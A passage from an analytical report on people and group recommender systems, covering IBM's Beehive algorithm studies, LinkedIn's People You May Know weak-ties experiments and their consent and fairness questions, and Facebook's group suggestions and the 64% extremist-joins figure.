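- Content matching suggests people whose text resembles the user's. It compares profile entries, status messages, photo captions, shared lists and tags, along with job title and location.
- Content plus link starts from the same comparison but also takes account of chains of three or four users, in which neighbours have connected or one has commented on the other's posts.
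- Friend-of-friend ranks people by the number of mutual friends.
- SONAR combines workplace records. It looks at who reports to whom, who has written papers or patents together, who shares projects, files or wiki pages, and who has commented on whose blog.

Content matching turns each user's text into a list of word weights. In the standard version of the method, a word's weight is the number of times the user wrote it, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of users divided by the number who wrote it. On a site with 10,000 users, a word that half of them use gets a factor of 0.3, and a word that only ten use gets a factor of 3. The similarity of two users is then

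similarity = (sum of the products of their weights for each word) / (length of one list × length of the other)

where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose Ana writes "meeting" four times and "sailing" once, which gives weights of 1.2 and 3. Bo also writes "meeting" four times, but mentions chess instead of sailing, an equally rare word. Their similarity is 0.14. Cem writes only "sailing" and scores 0.93 with Ana. The method therefore favours people who share unusual interests, and it needs no evidence that they have ever met.

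Friend-of-friend had suggestions for only 57.2% of users, since it can't suggest anyone to a user with no connections. SONAR had suggestions for 87.7%, presumably because even an employee who has never used the site has a manager and some teammates.

### What employees meant by a good suggestion

Chen and colleagues invited 500 users to a survey about suggested colleagues, and 258 replied. Respondents rated 82.5% of SONAR's suggestions as good, compared with 49.6% of those from content matching. But they already knew 85.9% of the people SONAR suggested and only 22.5% of those from content matching. Content matching produced the most good suggestions of people the respondents didn't already know.

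The last two rows of the table show how often people liked a suggestion, depending on whether they already knew the person. These rows are calculated from the other figures, assuming that all the percentages refer to the same set of suggestions. For example, 82.5% of SONAR's suggestions were good and 6.6% were good and new, so 75.9% were good and already known. Dividing by the 85.9% that were known gives 88%, the share of known suggestions that were good.

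| | SONAR | Content matching |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 82.5% | 49.6% |
| Already known to the user | 85.9% | 22.5% |
| Good and new | 6.6% | 30.1% |
| Rated good, among people already known | 88% | 87% |
| Rated good, among new people | 47% | 39% |

Users liked suggestions of people they knew about equally often whichever algorithm made them. The large gap in overall ratings comes almost entirely from how many acquaintances each algorithm suggested. If content matching had suggested as many acquaintances as SONAR, and users had still liked its suggestions of acquaintances and strangers at the same rates as before, they would have rated about 80% of its suggestions good. That would close more than nine-tenths of the gap between the two algorithms.

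"Useful" in this survey therefore mostly meant "I already know this person". That is reasonable on a site for colleagues, where a teammate belongs on the list and the recommender saves the user a search. Sacha Chua, who worked at IBM at the time, wrote in *Enterprise 2.0* (2009) that friend recommenders were "great for reminding me about people I already know" but not her way of meeting new ones. A company that wants its staff to make contacts they would otherwise lack, though, could pick the wrong algorithm if it went by the average rating.

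Content matching found more welcome new contacts than SONAR because it suggested far more strangers. Strangers made up more than three-quarters of its suggestions, compared with about one in seven of SONAR's, and users were no more likely to approve of its strangers than of SONAR's. Out of every 100 suggestions, content matching offered 30 people who were new and welcome, while SONAR offered about seven. It also made 33 more poor suggestions per 100. Whether content matching is the better choice depends on how much a new contact is worth and how quickly users stop looking at the suggestions.

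Just over half of the people invited to the survey replied. They probably liked the site more than those who didn't reply, which may have raised the ratings of all the algorithms. This bias seems less likely to explain a 33-point gap between two of them.

### The field test

Chen and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 3,000 users, divided into five groups of 600. Four groups each received suggestions from a different algorithm, while the fifth, a control group, saw other prompts to add friends. The researchers measured how many suggestions led to a connection, how many friends people gained and how many pages they viewed.

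All four algorithms expanded users' friend lists. Guy gives the share of suggestions that led to a connection, and the survey results indicate whom each algorithm mostly suggested:

| Algorithm | Suggestions that led to a connection | People suggested |
|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 59.7% | Mostly known |
| Friend-of-friend | 47.7% | Mostly known |
| Content plus link | 40.0% | Mostly unknown |
| Content matching | 30.5% | Mostly unknown |

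SONAR beat content matching here, as it did in the survey. Engagement and perceived usefulness agreed, but both were higher for people whom users already knew, so neither is an independent check on the value of new contacts.

The survey allows a rough estimate of how many accepted suggestions were new people, which the acceptance rates alone don't show. Suppose each algorithm suggested the same mix of known and new people in both studies, and that users accepted known people at one rate and new people at another, whichever algorithm suggested them. The results for SONAR and content matching then imply acceptance rates of 66% for known people and 20% for new ones. Out of 100 suggestions, content matching would produce about 16 connections with new people and SONAR about three, although SONAR would produce twice as many connections overall. It is a strong assumption that acceptance rates don't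 depend on the algorithm, though the survey ratings give it some support.

Random assignment makes the five arms of 600 users comparable, but not the subsets who received suggestions and acted on them, because a user had to visit Beehive during those three weeks and the algorithm had to have someone to suggest. Friend-of-friend's acceptance rate describes only people who already had connections, and they were probably more sociable than the rest. If sociable users accept half of all suggestions and others accept a quarter, an algorithm that can serve only sociable users will show a 50% acceptance rate, while an equally good algorithm that serves both kinds in equal numbers will show 37.5%.

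Coverage also affects how many connections each algorithm produces. Suppose 1,000 users visit and each gets one suggestion if the algorithm has one. At the rates above, SONAR would make 877 suggestions and produce about 524 connections, while friend-of-friend would make 572 and produce about 273. SONAR's acceptance rate is 12 points higher, but it would produce almost twice as many connections. A fairer comparison divides the friends gained in each arm by everyone assigned to it, including those who never saw a suggestion. This keeps the benefit of randomization but dilutes the effect by including people who did not visit.

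The control group saw other friending prompts, so the comparison measures what personal suggestions add to general encouragement. The effect compared with no prompting was probably larger. A user in one arm could also have connected with someone in another and added to that person's count, which would blur the difference between the arms. Three weeks is a short time to test such a feature, given how interest in the Fringe widget faded.

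### Who ended up connected with whom

Daly and colleagues studied the same four kinds of recommender on the site, which IBM had by then renamed SocialBlue. According to *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016), Daly's team divided users into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one algorithm. The team then compared the resulting subnetworks on how connections were distributed, how tightly people clustered and how active users were. This was probably the same experiment as the field test, since the group sizes match.

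The friend-of-friend algorithm favoured popular people the most. Su and colleagues explain why with a theorem about suggestions drawn by two-step random walks. In a network that is random apart from how many connections each person has, a walk's chance of ending at someone is proportional to the number of people already connected to them. A colleague with 50 such connections is suggested about ten times as often as one with five. Content matching had no such bias, and Guy notes that it often suggested people with few connections or none.

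As a result, the friend-of-friend network had fewer people than the content-matching network, but more connections per person on average. Its average was higher partly because it left out everyone the algorithm failed to bring into the network. For example, 600 ties among 300 people give an average of four each, while the same number of ties among 600 people gives an average of two.

Daly and colleagues also measured betweenness, which is high for a person who lies on many of the shortest paths between other people. Content matching and SONAR raised it more than the other two algorithms did. This makes sense for content matching, since a stranger with a shared interest may be far away in the network. SONAR's result is more surprising, because it mostly suggested acquaintances. One possible reason is that two people who work together every day can still be far apart on a new site where neither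 has many connections. Suggesting them to each other can then link distant parts of the online network, even though they already know each other.

The effect on homophily depended on the attribute measured. Content matching leaned most towards people in the same country and least towards people in the same organizational unit. SONAR did roughly the reverse, and substantially increased connections both across countries and within units. A plausible explanation is that content matching uses locations and local topics, while SONAR uses the organization chart and project lists, and teams in an international company often span several countries. Measuring only country or only unit would have led to opposite conclusions about whether SONAR mixed staff.

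Daly and colleagues found that employees also accepted suggestions more often when the suggested person worked in their own division, as Huang, Tiwari and Shah report in *Structural Diversity in Social Recommender Systems*. SONAR's ranking and its users' choices therefore probably both favoured ties within a unit, and simulations suggest that repeating this combination amplifies homophily. Three weeks of suggestions would include little of that repetition.

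The site's network can become more homophilous by unit without narrowing anyone's real circle of contacts. When two people from the same office connect on the site, they record a relationship that already existed. The new connections could still affect employees if posts travel along them, because staff would then mostly read news from their own unit.

### Familiar faces and new contacts

Other research on suggested contacts finds a similar preference for the familiar. Huang and colleagues examined a month of suggestions from LinkedIn's People You May Know feature, counting how many people in small sets of suggestions were connected to one another. Members sent more invitations when the set was close-knit. The researchers think this is because a person who knows one member of a tight group usually knows several, so one invitation leads to the next. They found the same pattern when members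 uploaded their own address books, where no algorithm had chosen the people.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern for engagement. After they left out loosely attached contacts, members whose contacts formed more separate clusters visited LinkedIn more often. So the sets of suggestions that drew the most invitations would not build the kind of networks associated with more visits. Both results are correlations, and members who visit often may have more varied contacts to begin with.

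IBM's researchers also tried deliberately recommending strangers. Their StrangerRS system, which Guy describes, built one network of people similar to the user and another of people the user was likely to know, then subtracted the second from the first. It suggested viewing a stranger's profile or reading their blog, because the researchers thought asking someone to connect would be premature. About two-thirds of the suggested people were strangers, and users found them significantly more interesting than randomly chosen people.

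Each user saw nine suggestions, and 67% of these lists contained at least one stranger whom the user rated 3 or higher on a five-point scale of interest. If every suggestion had the same chance of success, that chance would need to be only about 12% to produce this result. The average would be somewhat higher if some users' lists were much better than others'. Guy argues that a successful suggestion is worth more here because it reveals someone the user didn't know existed, and that such a recommender suits users who have already added the people they know.

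New employees differ because they have few contacts to be reminded of. In another IBM study, Freyne and colleagues used company records to suggest both people and content to new users of an employee site. These users visited, viewed and contributed more. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) also credits the suggestions with better retention. Suggestions of people worked best when they favoured the site's most active members, even if the newcomer had weaker ties to them. But Guy points out that this can concentrate connections on a few people in the long run. Friend-of-friend suggestions had the same effect on Beehive.

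*Offline* tests, which don't involve live users, can also favour familiar suggestions. Researchers hide some of a network's ties from the algorithm, or use ties that formed later, and count how many it predicts. A suggestion is correct if the tie formed anyway. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2018), in *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties*, argue that correct predictions may not all be equally valuable. They propose giving credit for ties between communities, and more credit when those ties join many different pairs of communities instead of the same two.

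On Twitter data, they found that more diverse suggestions led to more diverse information flowing through the network. They calculated how a network would change by assuming that users accept all the top suggestions, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Beehive illustrates the problem, since content matching offered the most new contacts of the four algorithms but had the lowest acceptance rate.

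### What recent studies have added

On Beehive, an algorithm could get its suggestions accepted by finding the right people or by giving users a convincing reason to connect. A mutual friend does both, and a 2025 field experiment separated the two effects. The researchers followed social media users from an account they controlled and randomized whether its followers included someone the user already had a tie to. According to *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025), users were 35% more likely to follow back when there was such a mutual contact. Additional control conditions traced the effect to a minimal cue of a possible mutual follower. In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) present the experiment as evidence that shared connections directly help people connect online.

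Some of friend-of-friend's success on Beehive may therefore have come from people treating mutual friends as a reason to accept. If a similar cue had raised content matching's acceptance rate by 35%, the rate would have gone from 30.5% to about 41%, more than half of the way to friend-of-friend's 47.7%. This comparison is rough because the 2025 experiment involved follows from an unfamiliar account, not suggestions among colleagues. The effect in that experiment was also larger where the existing tie was stronger. MIT Sloan (2025) notes that shared interests and social context still contribute to why friends of friends connect.

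*Teammate Invitation Networks* (2023) studied connections with more at stake than a friend list: the 1,048 invitations that 410 people sent while forming 63 teams. It used exponential random graph models, which estimate how much each feature of a pair, such as having worked together, changes the odds of a tie while accounting for patterns in the rest of the network. Online recommendations predicted who invited whom, even after accounting for prior collaboration. This suggests that recommenders can do more than remind people of old colleagues. But the recommendations may also have picked out people whom users would have invited anyway, for reasons the model didn't include, so this is weaker evidence of an effect than a randomized comparison.

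Platforms now routinely run randomized comparisons, though they often measure a narrower set of outcomes than IBM did. In *PAIR* (2026), LinkedIn reports an A/B test on Premium Browsemaps, a feature that recommends member profiles. The treatment replaced the numerical representations used to find candidates. Clicks on the recommendations rose by 7.5% and retention of Premium subscribers by 2.1%. Loading time and the number of members who received recommendations barely changed.

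*PAIR* suggests that better discovery of profiles and more exposure for them explain the gain in retention. Random assignment supports a short-term effect of the new system but doesn't establish that explanation, and the paper says that effects on subscriptions need longer observation. Clicks and retention also don't show whether members were finding new people or looking up ones they already knew. On Beehive, the survey question that separated the two reversed the ranking of SONAR and content matching.

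## LinkedIn's People You May Know experiments

LinkedIn has also used tests of its suggestions to study whether members changed jobs, a much less immediate outcome of a click than a subscription. Its people recommender, People You May Know, accounted for more than half of all connections on the site, according to *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012). Other recommenders accounted for more than half of group joins and of job applications. These figures don't show how many of the connections members would have made anyway. That number could be large, since at IBM the algorithms whose suggestions users accepted most often mainly suggested colleagues they already knew.

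In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four colleagues used random variation in these suggestions to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument that people find jobs more often through weak ties, such as acquaintances, than through close friends. Friends tend to know about the same openings, while acquaintances move in other circles. Granovetter had asked people how they found their jobs, but people who make weak ties may have other qualities that get them hired, as Sinan Aral of MIT, the senior author of the 2022 paper, told Scientific American in *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*.

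### What LinkedIn varied

The recommender combined three predictions: the chance that a member would invite a given person, the chance that this person would accept, and how much the two would engage with each other afterwards. Each prediction had a weight, and changing the weights changed the order of the suggestions. Suppose the weighted predictions simply add up, and each runs from 0 to 1:

| Candidate | Invitation | Acceptance | Engagement | Score, equal weights | Score, engagement counted double |
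|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former teammate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Acquaintance at another company | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The teammate ranks first when the weights are equal, and the acquaintance ranks first when engagement counts double. LinkedIn's variants tuned these parts or added new data sources. The number of mutual contacts was one of the model's most important inputs, so the variants also differed in how many close and distant people they suggested. A greater weight on invitations would probably favour close people, because Huang and colleagues found that members sent more invitations when the suggested people knew one another.

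The experiments came in two waves:

| | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Over 4 million, 98.8% of them in the US | Over 16 million, on every inhabited continent |
| New ties | Over 19 million | About 2 billion |
| Unit of analysis | Each new tie | Each member |
| Main outcome | Joining a contact's employer | Job applications within three months |

Members in the second wave also sent more than 70 million applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs. But the estimates of which ties led to jobs come from the first wave, because too little time had passed to follow the second. The headline figure of 20 million people therefore overstates the evidence on jobs, since the first wave had about a fifth as many people, almost all in one country.

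In 2019, LinkedIn compared seven variants of People You May Know (A to G) with a control. Members formed more weak ties under variants A and E, and fewer under F and G. Variant F left the total number of new ties about the same, so its members must have formed more strong ones, while G lowered the total. Because the proportion of weak ties and the total number of new ties did not always change together, the researchers could distinguish the effect of forming weaker ties from the effect of forming more ties.

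The variants changed the average number of new ties by less than one per member. Members formed about 125 new ties each (two billion ties among 16 million members), so they would have formed most of them under any variant. This small change is one reason the researchers needed millions of people to detect an effect.

### Measuring weak ties

The researchers measured how strongly members i and j were tied as

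structural tie strength = M / (Di + Dj − M − 2)

where M is the number of their mutual contacts, and Di and Dj are the total numbers of contacts each has. The denominator counts everyone connected to at least one of them, leaving out the two themselves. If Ana has 102 contacts, Bo has 60 and they share 10, the strength is 10/150, or 0.067. If they share 30, it is 30/130, or 0.23. Ten mutual contacts can also make a fairly strong tie when both networks are small. For two people with 30 contacts each, the strength is 10/48, or 0.21. A new tie counted as weak if its strength was below the median before the experiment.

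The paper also uses the plain number of mutual contacts, and a measure called interaction intensity, based on how many messages two members exchanged.

A member's network diversity is one minus their local clustering coefficient, which is the share of all pairs of their contacts that are connected to each other. A member with four contacts has six pairs of contacts. If two of those pairs are connected, clustering is 0.33 and diversity is 0.67. Average diversity was between about 0.90 and 0.93 in most US states.

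The two measures don't always change in the same direction. A new contact raises a member's diversity if the number of mutual contacts is below the member's clustering multiplied by their existing number of contacts. For someone with 500 contacts and a clustering of 0.08, the threshold is 40. A new contact with 25 mutual contacts would make this member's network more diverse, even though 25 is well above the number the researchers found most useful for jobs.

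### The instrumental-variable estimate

Members who want a new job add contacts, and contacts may help them get one. Comparing members with many and few weak ties would mix the two effects. To separate them, the analysis used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the suspected cause, doesn't depend on the person's other characteristics, and affects the outcome only through that cause. The instrumental variable was the experiment variant to which LinkedIn had randomly assigned each member.

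The first stage estimates how many weak and strong ties each variant added compared with the control. The second stage relates job outcomes only to those predicted ties, leaving out other differences in members' networks.

Suppose variant 1 adds 0.2 weak ties and 0.1 strong ties per member, and raises job applications by 0.07 per member. Variant 2 adds 0.3 strong ties and no weak ones, and raises applications by 0.03, so each strong tie leads to 0.1 extra applications. Strong ties then account for 0.01 of variant 1's increase, and its 0.2 weak ties account for the other 0.06, or 0.3 applications each. With more variants, no single pair of estimates will fit every result exactly, so the researchers used two-stage least squares to find the best fit.

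The estimate needs four conditions:

- Assignment must be random. LinkedIn's testing platform assigned each member independently.
- The variants must change the ties that members form, which they did, if only slightly.
- Members must not respond in the opposite direction to a variant, for example by adding more weak ties because it promoted strong ones. The researchers consider this unlikely, since members mostly act on the suggestions at the top of the list.
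- The variants must affect jobs only through the new ties. They left job recommendations and job search alone, and had no considerable effect on how much members posted, commented or sent messages.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. A member might look at a suggested stranger's profile, notice the employer and apply there without sending an invitation. The method would attribute the resulting job to the ties the variant created.

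The first wave has another problem, because the researchers compared individual ties, while LinkedIn had randomized members. The variant influenced which ties formed. If a variant with more distant suggestions prompted more job hunters to send invitations, its ties would lead to more jobs even if tie strength made no difference. Comparing all members assigned to each variant, whether or not they accepted any suggestions, avoids this problem. The researchers also made this comparison, and medium-strength ties had the best results, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm a difference between weak, medium and strong ties.

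### Which ties led to jobs

The researchers recorded a "job transmission" when a member joined a company where a contact had already worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year. They didn't observe referrals, so the count includes people who would have joined a large employer without any help.

In plain correlations, strong ties were more likely to lead to jobs, as earlier studies of Facebook users had found. The instrumental-variable estimates reversed this. The chance that a tie led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. According to a New York Times report by Natasha Singer, reprinted in the NZ Herald, people who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get a job at one of those contacts' companies as people who received more suggestions of strong ties. The chance was below about half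 a percent for any single tie, so this doubling means at most a few extra jobs per thousand new ties.

The drop beyond ten mutual contacts may be weak evidence about close colleagues, because the experiment created only new connections. Two people who share 30 contacts and still haven't connected may dislike each other, or may have nothing to tell each other that their mutual contacts haven't already passed on. Dashun Wang, a professor at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that the study covered only successful job searches, and that people need close friends to get through the rejections that come first.

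When tie strength was measured by interaction intensity, the weakest ties led to jobs most often and the strongest least often, with little difference among those in between. This measure gives weaker evidence of causation because the researchers could count messages only after two members had connected, and how much the members wrote to each other could depend on what the connection led to.

The comparison of industries uses applications from the 2019 wave. Overall, weak ties led to more applications than strong ones. The advantage was larger in industries that relied more on information technology, software or robots, or whose work was better suited to artificial intelligence or remote work. Strong ties did better in industries with little software use or automation. In MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment*, Aral suggests that digital industries change quickly, which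 makes a wide range of contacts more valuable. The researchers divided industries in six ways, but these overlap heavily, so the results are closer to one finding than six. Rajkumar (2022), in *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*, a talk that shares the paper's title, points out that people form fewer weak ties when they work remotely, although weak ties seem to help most in remote-friendly industries.

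None of these outcomes measures what members thought of the suggestions. LinkedIn's 2012 presentation recommends asking users directly how useful a recommendation is, partly so that engineers don't misread clicks.

### Weak ties and different people

The experiment varied structural reach, meaning how far a member's ties extend across the network, and the paper reports no effects on the mix of contacts by race, gender or class. The results therefore don't show that suggesting weaker ties reduces homophily, or that reducing homophily helps people find work. People with few mutual contacts can still have similar backgrounds. For example, an engineer whose colleagues are 85% men could receive suggestions from five other engineering firms where 85% of the staff are also men. Network diversity would rise because the new contacts would share few connections with the old ones, but the gender mix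 would stay the same. Conversely, a close colleague of another race, with 40 mutual contacts, would count as a strong tie.

The two are probably related in many networks. In the earlier two-group example, random pairs crossed groups more often than friends of friends did, so suggestions from further away in the network would be more mixed. This holds only for attributes that divide the network into clusters, and users may still turn down people who differ from them. The effect can also vary by attribute. In the IBM networks, the same recommender mixed staff across countries but concentrated ties within organizational units.

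LinkedIn could have used the same design to measure the composition of members' new ties. For each variant, it could have calculated the share of new ties that crossed gender or class lines, or joined people from different schools, and compared that share with the control group's. Random assignment would support this comparison as well as it supports the comparison of weak ties.

Homophily may also affect who gains from weak ties. Brian Uzzi, another Northwestern professor, told Scientific American that immigrant and disadvantaged groups find weak ties harder to form. An MIT thesis, *Network Effects on Outcomes and Unequal Distribution of Resources*, reports that higher-status people benefit more from each bit of networking, and attributes this to the unequal spread of information caused by homophily. The LinkedIn estimates average over such differences. If contacts mostly share job leads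 with people like themselves, extra weak ties could raise the average number of jobs and also widen the gap between groups.

### Interference between members

The researchers tried to limit interference between the arms by counting only ties that each member initiated through the recommender. They considered three ways interference could still arise.

A member's contacts might have seen changes in the member's behaviour, such as more posts, but the variants barely affected posts, comments or messages. Someone might also have received an invitation from a person they were about to invite, so that the tie was counted as the other person's, but members in every arm received about the same number of invitations. Both checks seem fairly convincing.

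For the third, that new ties might change other members' suggestions, they argue that LinkedIn has so many members that the recommender could replace any lost candidate with a similar one, and that its inputs didn't change often enough for new ties to affect suggestions immediately. The second point may be weaker for 2019 than for 2015. Raghavan's 2018 talk, *Building Near Realtime Contextual Recommendations for Active Communities on LinkedIn*, described People You May Know while discussing recommendations that respond almost at once. Lakshmikanth, an engineering manager at LinkedIn, describes a later move from batch processing to real-time systems, which would make the assumption harder to defend in a new test.

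Equal numbers of invitations in every arm make the arms comparable, but the test result can still differ from the effect of launching a variant to everyone. Suppose LinkedIn gives a variant to a tenth of its members, and it leads each of them to initiate 0.2 more ties. Members in both arms receive about 0.02 extra ties each, so the difference between the arms is 0.2. If everyone had the variant, each member would initiate 0.2 more ties and receive 0.2 more, for a launch effect of 0.4. The estimated benefit per tie could still be right, but the test would measure only half of the change in members' networks.

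Competition for jobs may matter more, and it isn't among the three channels. When a contact helps one member get a job, another applicant, perhaps in the control group, doesn't get it. The experiment can therefore show that weak ties helped the members who had them, but not that the same ties would create more jobs if everyone had them. LinkedIn's 2012 presentation had already listed the possibility that a gain was only a "zero-sum game" among the pitfalls of A/B tests. It also included warnings that random sampling destroys network effects and that a new job recommender could show twice its lasting effect in the first week because of its novelty.

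### Consent

Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022) notes that LinkedIn didn't tell members the tests were under way. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, told the New York Times, as the NZ Herald reported, that some users seemed to have had better access to job opportunities than others. He argued that researchers should consider such long-term consequences in advance.

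LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement, privacy policy and members' settings, and that the research had been done "without any experimentation on members." This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which calls the members "experimental subjects." The privacy policy allowed the company to use personal data to research workplace trends, but it didn't mention running tests on members. The policy for outside researchers explicitly barred them from experimenting on members. Science, which published the paper, said it had understood that the experiments operated under LinkedIn's user agreements.

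Rajkumar said that "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." That doesn't fit easily with the study's conclusion, since variants F and G gave members fewer of the ties it found most useful. As a rough illustration, if a variant left 900,000 members with an average of 0.2 fewer weak ties each, and each lost tie would have carried an extra 0.2% chance of a job, about 360 of them would have missed a job. The average loss per member would be tiny, and other applicants may have filled the same jobs. But LinkedIn could not have identified the people affected or told them.

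The better defence is that nobody knew beforehand which variant would help. Earlier correlations had suggested that strong ties would help more, and any platform has to choose some ranking. Aral defended the experiment as a way to find a better algorithm and then give it to everyone. However, LinkedIn said the study had not led it to change People You May Know, though it had used the findings elsewhere, for instance in a tool that notifies members when a contact, or a contact's contact, is hiring.

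Accounts differ on how the research began. The NZ Herald reports that LinkedIn designed the tests to improve its suggestions, and that the researchers thought of using them to study jobs only after the first wave. MIT News reports that the group developed the idea at MIT and got the chance to engineer the experiment after a member, Guillaume Saint-Jacques, joined LinkedIn. The difference matters for consent because routine product testing is easier to justify under general terms of use than an experiment planned to measure people's job prospects. The paper describes a retrospective analysis and lists approval from MIT's ethics board. An earlier Facebook study, in which the company altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' feeds for a week, received less review. Cornell, whose professor helped design that study, said its board hadn't needed to review it.

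### Inequality as an outcome of A/B tests

By then LinkedIn had also begun to check whether its tests widened gaps between members. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe how the company applied a measure of income inequality, the Atkinson index, to outcomes such as visits and job applications:

A = 1 − (average of x^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε)) / (average of x)

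Here x is each member's value, such as visits per week, and ε is a number (other than 1) that represents how much the company dislikes inequality. Suppose ε is 0.5. If two members each visit five times a week, the index is 0. If a new feature leads one of them to visit once and the other nine times, the average is still five, but the index rises to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. An ordinary A/B test, which compares averages, would show no effect. An index of 0.2 means that someone with this ε would give up 20% of all visits to have the rest spread equally. LinkedIn suggests finding ε by asking decision-makers how much of the total they would sacrifice for a more equal split.

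LinkedIn compares the inequality index in treatment and control, and also estimates it for the whole site. The site-wide estimate matters when a test leaves out the least active members. A feature that helps moderately active members catch up with the most active would lower inequality within the test but leave the excluded members further behind.

Each month, LinkedIn's reviewers went through all the experiments, picked those with the largest effects on inequality in either direction, and asked the teams responsible whether they had intended these effects, which they often had not. One team promoted a feature without harming other parts of the site on average, but inequality in engagement rose, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the change. Another feature, Instant Job Notifications, told suitable job seekers about openings within minutes. It narrowed the gap in applications between well-connected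 and poorly connected members, partly because poorly connected members were less likely to hear about jobs through their contacts. The size of the effect is unknown because LinkedIn multiplied the published figures by a random number to keep them confidential.

In that comparison, "well-connected" meant being in the top 20% for network diversity, the same measure of structure that the jobs study used. Saint-Jacques and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of People You May Know experiments in which greater diversity made members more likely to change jobs. That analysis covered San Francisco Bay Area members and counted the positions on their profiles. Its preferred estimate had a p-value of about 0.07, which is fairly weak support for using diversity as a proxy for opportunity.

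The Atkinson index needs no information about gender or race, so it can reveal a gap that nobody thought to look for, but it can't show whom a change favours. If the members with one visit and nine visits swapped places, the index would stay the same, so a recommender could move connections from women to men without changing it. Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn also wanted to ensure that changes didn't disadvantage people by legally protected characteristics. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) presents methods for this, such as testing whether a change makes men and women more equally represented among people who post. Rajkumar describes Project Every Member, a programme that calculates several inequality statistics for every A/B test and records what the product team decides.

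VentureBeat reports that LinkedIn has since changed People You May Know. The recommender had been directing very large numbers of invitations to a few popular members, and its training data came mostly from frequent users, which made it favour them further. LinkedIn lowered the ranking of people who already had many unanswered invitations. Members sent 1% fewer invitations, but the people who received them visited 1% more often. A second change gave qualified frequent and infrequent members equal representation in the suggestions. Infrequent members then received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, with no major effect on frequent members.

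Albert Cui, a LinkedIn product manager, said the company hoped to measure fairness by age, race and gender next. Counting invitations by gender would show whether women received fewer than men. To measure homophily, LinkedIn would also have to record who sent the invitations, since women could receive as many as men and still get nearly all of them from other women.

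## Facebook's group suggestions

The best-known figure about a group recommender is from an internal Facebook presentation of 2016: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." Most of this activity came from two features, Groups You Should Join and Discover. Unlike LinkedIn's estimates, the figure does not come from an experiment that varied suggestions at random. The Wall Street Journal made the presentation public in a report by Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Its listed author is Monica Lee, a sociologist and Facebook researcher. The presentation also described extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on them.

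Other employees said the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups. Facebook wouldn't tell the reporters how it had addressed the problem. A spokeswoman said the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had strengthened its policies against harmful content.

### What the 64% figure measures

The figure is a share of joins, presumably those in which a user clicked on a suggestion. Some later reports described it as a share of people. The Markup, a nonprofit news site, wrote in *Facebook Says "Technical Issues" Were the Cause of Broken Promise to Congress* (2021) that 64% of new members had joined because of the recommendations. The share of people could be quite different, because someone who joins ten groups counts ten times in a share of joins.

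The 64% figure also has no baseline from other kinds of groups. In an open letter, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2017), wrote that more than a billion people were active members of groups, and that most didn't look for groups themselves but received invitations from friends or suggestions from Facebook. If the tools also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, they would not have favoured extremist groups, but they would still have brought in most of the extremist groups' new members. The remedy might differ, though, because Facebook could then filter out extremist groups without changing its ranking.

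The words "due to" are the larger problem. An attributed join is one that came through the tool, while a caused join is one that would not have happened without it. The presentation's percentage seems to count attributed joins. Suppose extremist groups gain 100 members, 64 of them through suggestions, and 40% of those 64 would have found the group anyway, through a friend or a search. The tool then caused about 38 of the 100 joins. Other assumptions give very different answers:

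| Share of the 64 joins that would have happened anyway | Joins the tool caused | Joins there would have been without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 36 |
| 20% | 51 | 49 |
| 40% | 38 | 62 |
| 60% | 26 | 74 |
| 80% | 13 | 87 |

The share of joins that would have happened anyway could be high, because a recommender picks groups that suit the user, and the user's friends often already belong to them. But attribution can also miss joins that the tool did cause. If half of the 38 new members each brought in one friend who would not otherwise have joined, Facebook would log those 19 joins as invitations, although the tool would have caused 57 joins in total.

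Facebook could have settled this by withholding the suggestions from a random set of users. Suppose a million users who still see suggestions join extremist groups 1,000 times, 640 of them through suggestions, while another million who see none join 620 times. The suggestions then caused 380 joins, fewer than the 640 that the logs attribute to them. If every join were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 300 to 460, but it would be wider in practice because a few people join many groups.

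The same test could have shown whether people without suggestions joined other kinds of groups instead, and how many of their fellow members shared their politics. It would probably have understated the effect of launching the tools, because users without them would still have received invitations from friends who had them.

### "Meaningful" groups and a wider range of suggestions

Facebook was meanwhile trying to bring far more people into groups. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that over 100 million people were in "very meaningful" groups, which quickly became the most important part of a member's experience of the site. By June 2017 the company had a simpler definition, under which a group was meaningful for anyone who spent at least 30 minutes a week in it, according to *Facebook wants to nudge you into 'meaningful' online groups* (2017). Facebook estimated that 130 million users were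 in such groups and wanted more than a billion by 2022.

Zuckerberg credited better suggestions with much of the progress. "In the first 6 months, we helped 50% more people join meaningful communities," he wrote, in a post that BuzzFeed News quotes in *Facebook Quietly Suspended Political Group Recommendations Ahead Of The US Presidential Election*. If the 130 million includes this increase, about 43 million people joined such groups in those six months. The 50% figure compares two points in time, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestions from that of anything else that drew people into groups during the period.

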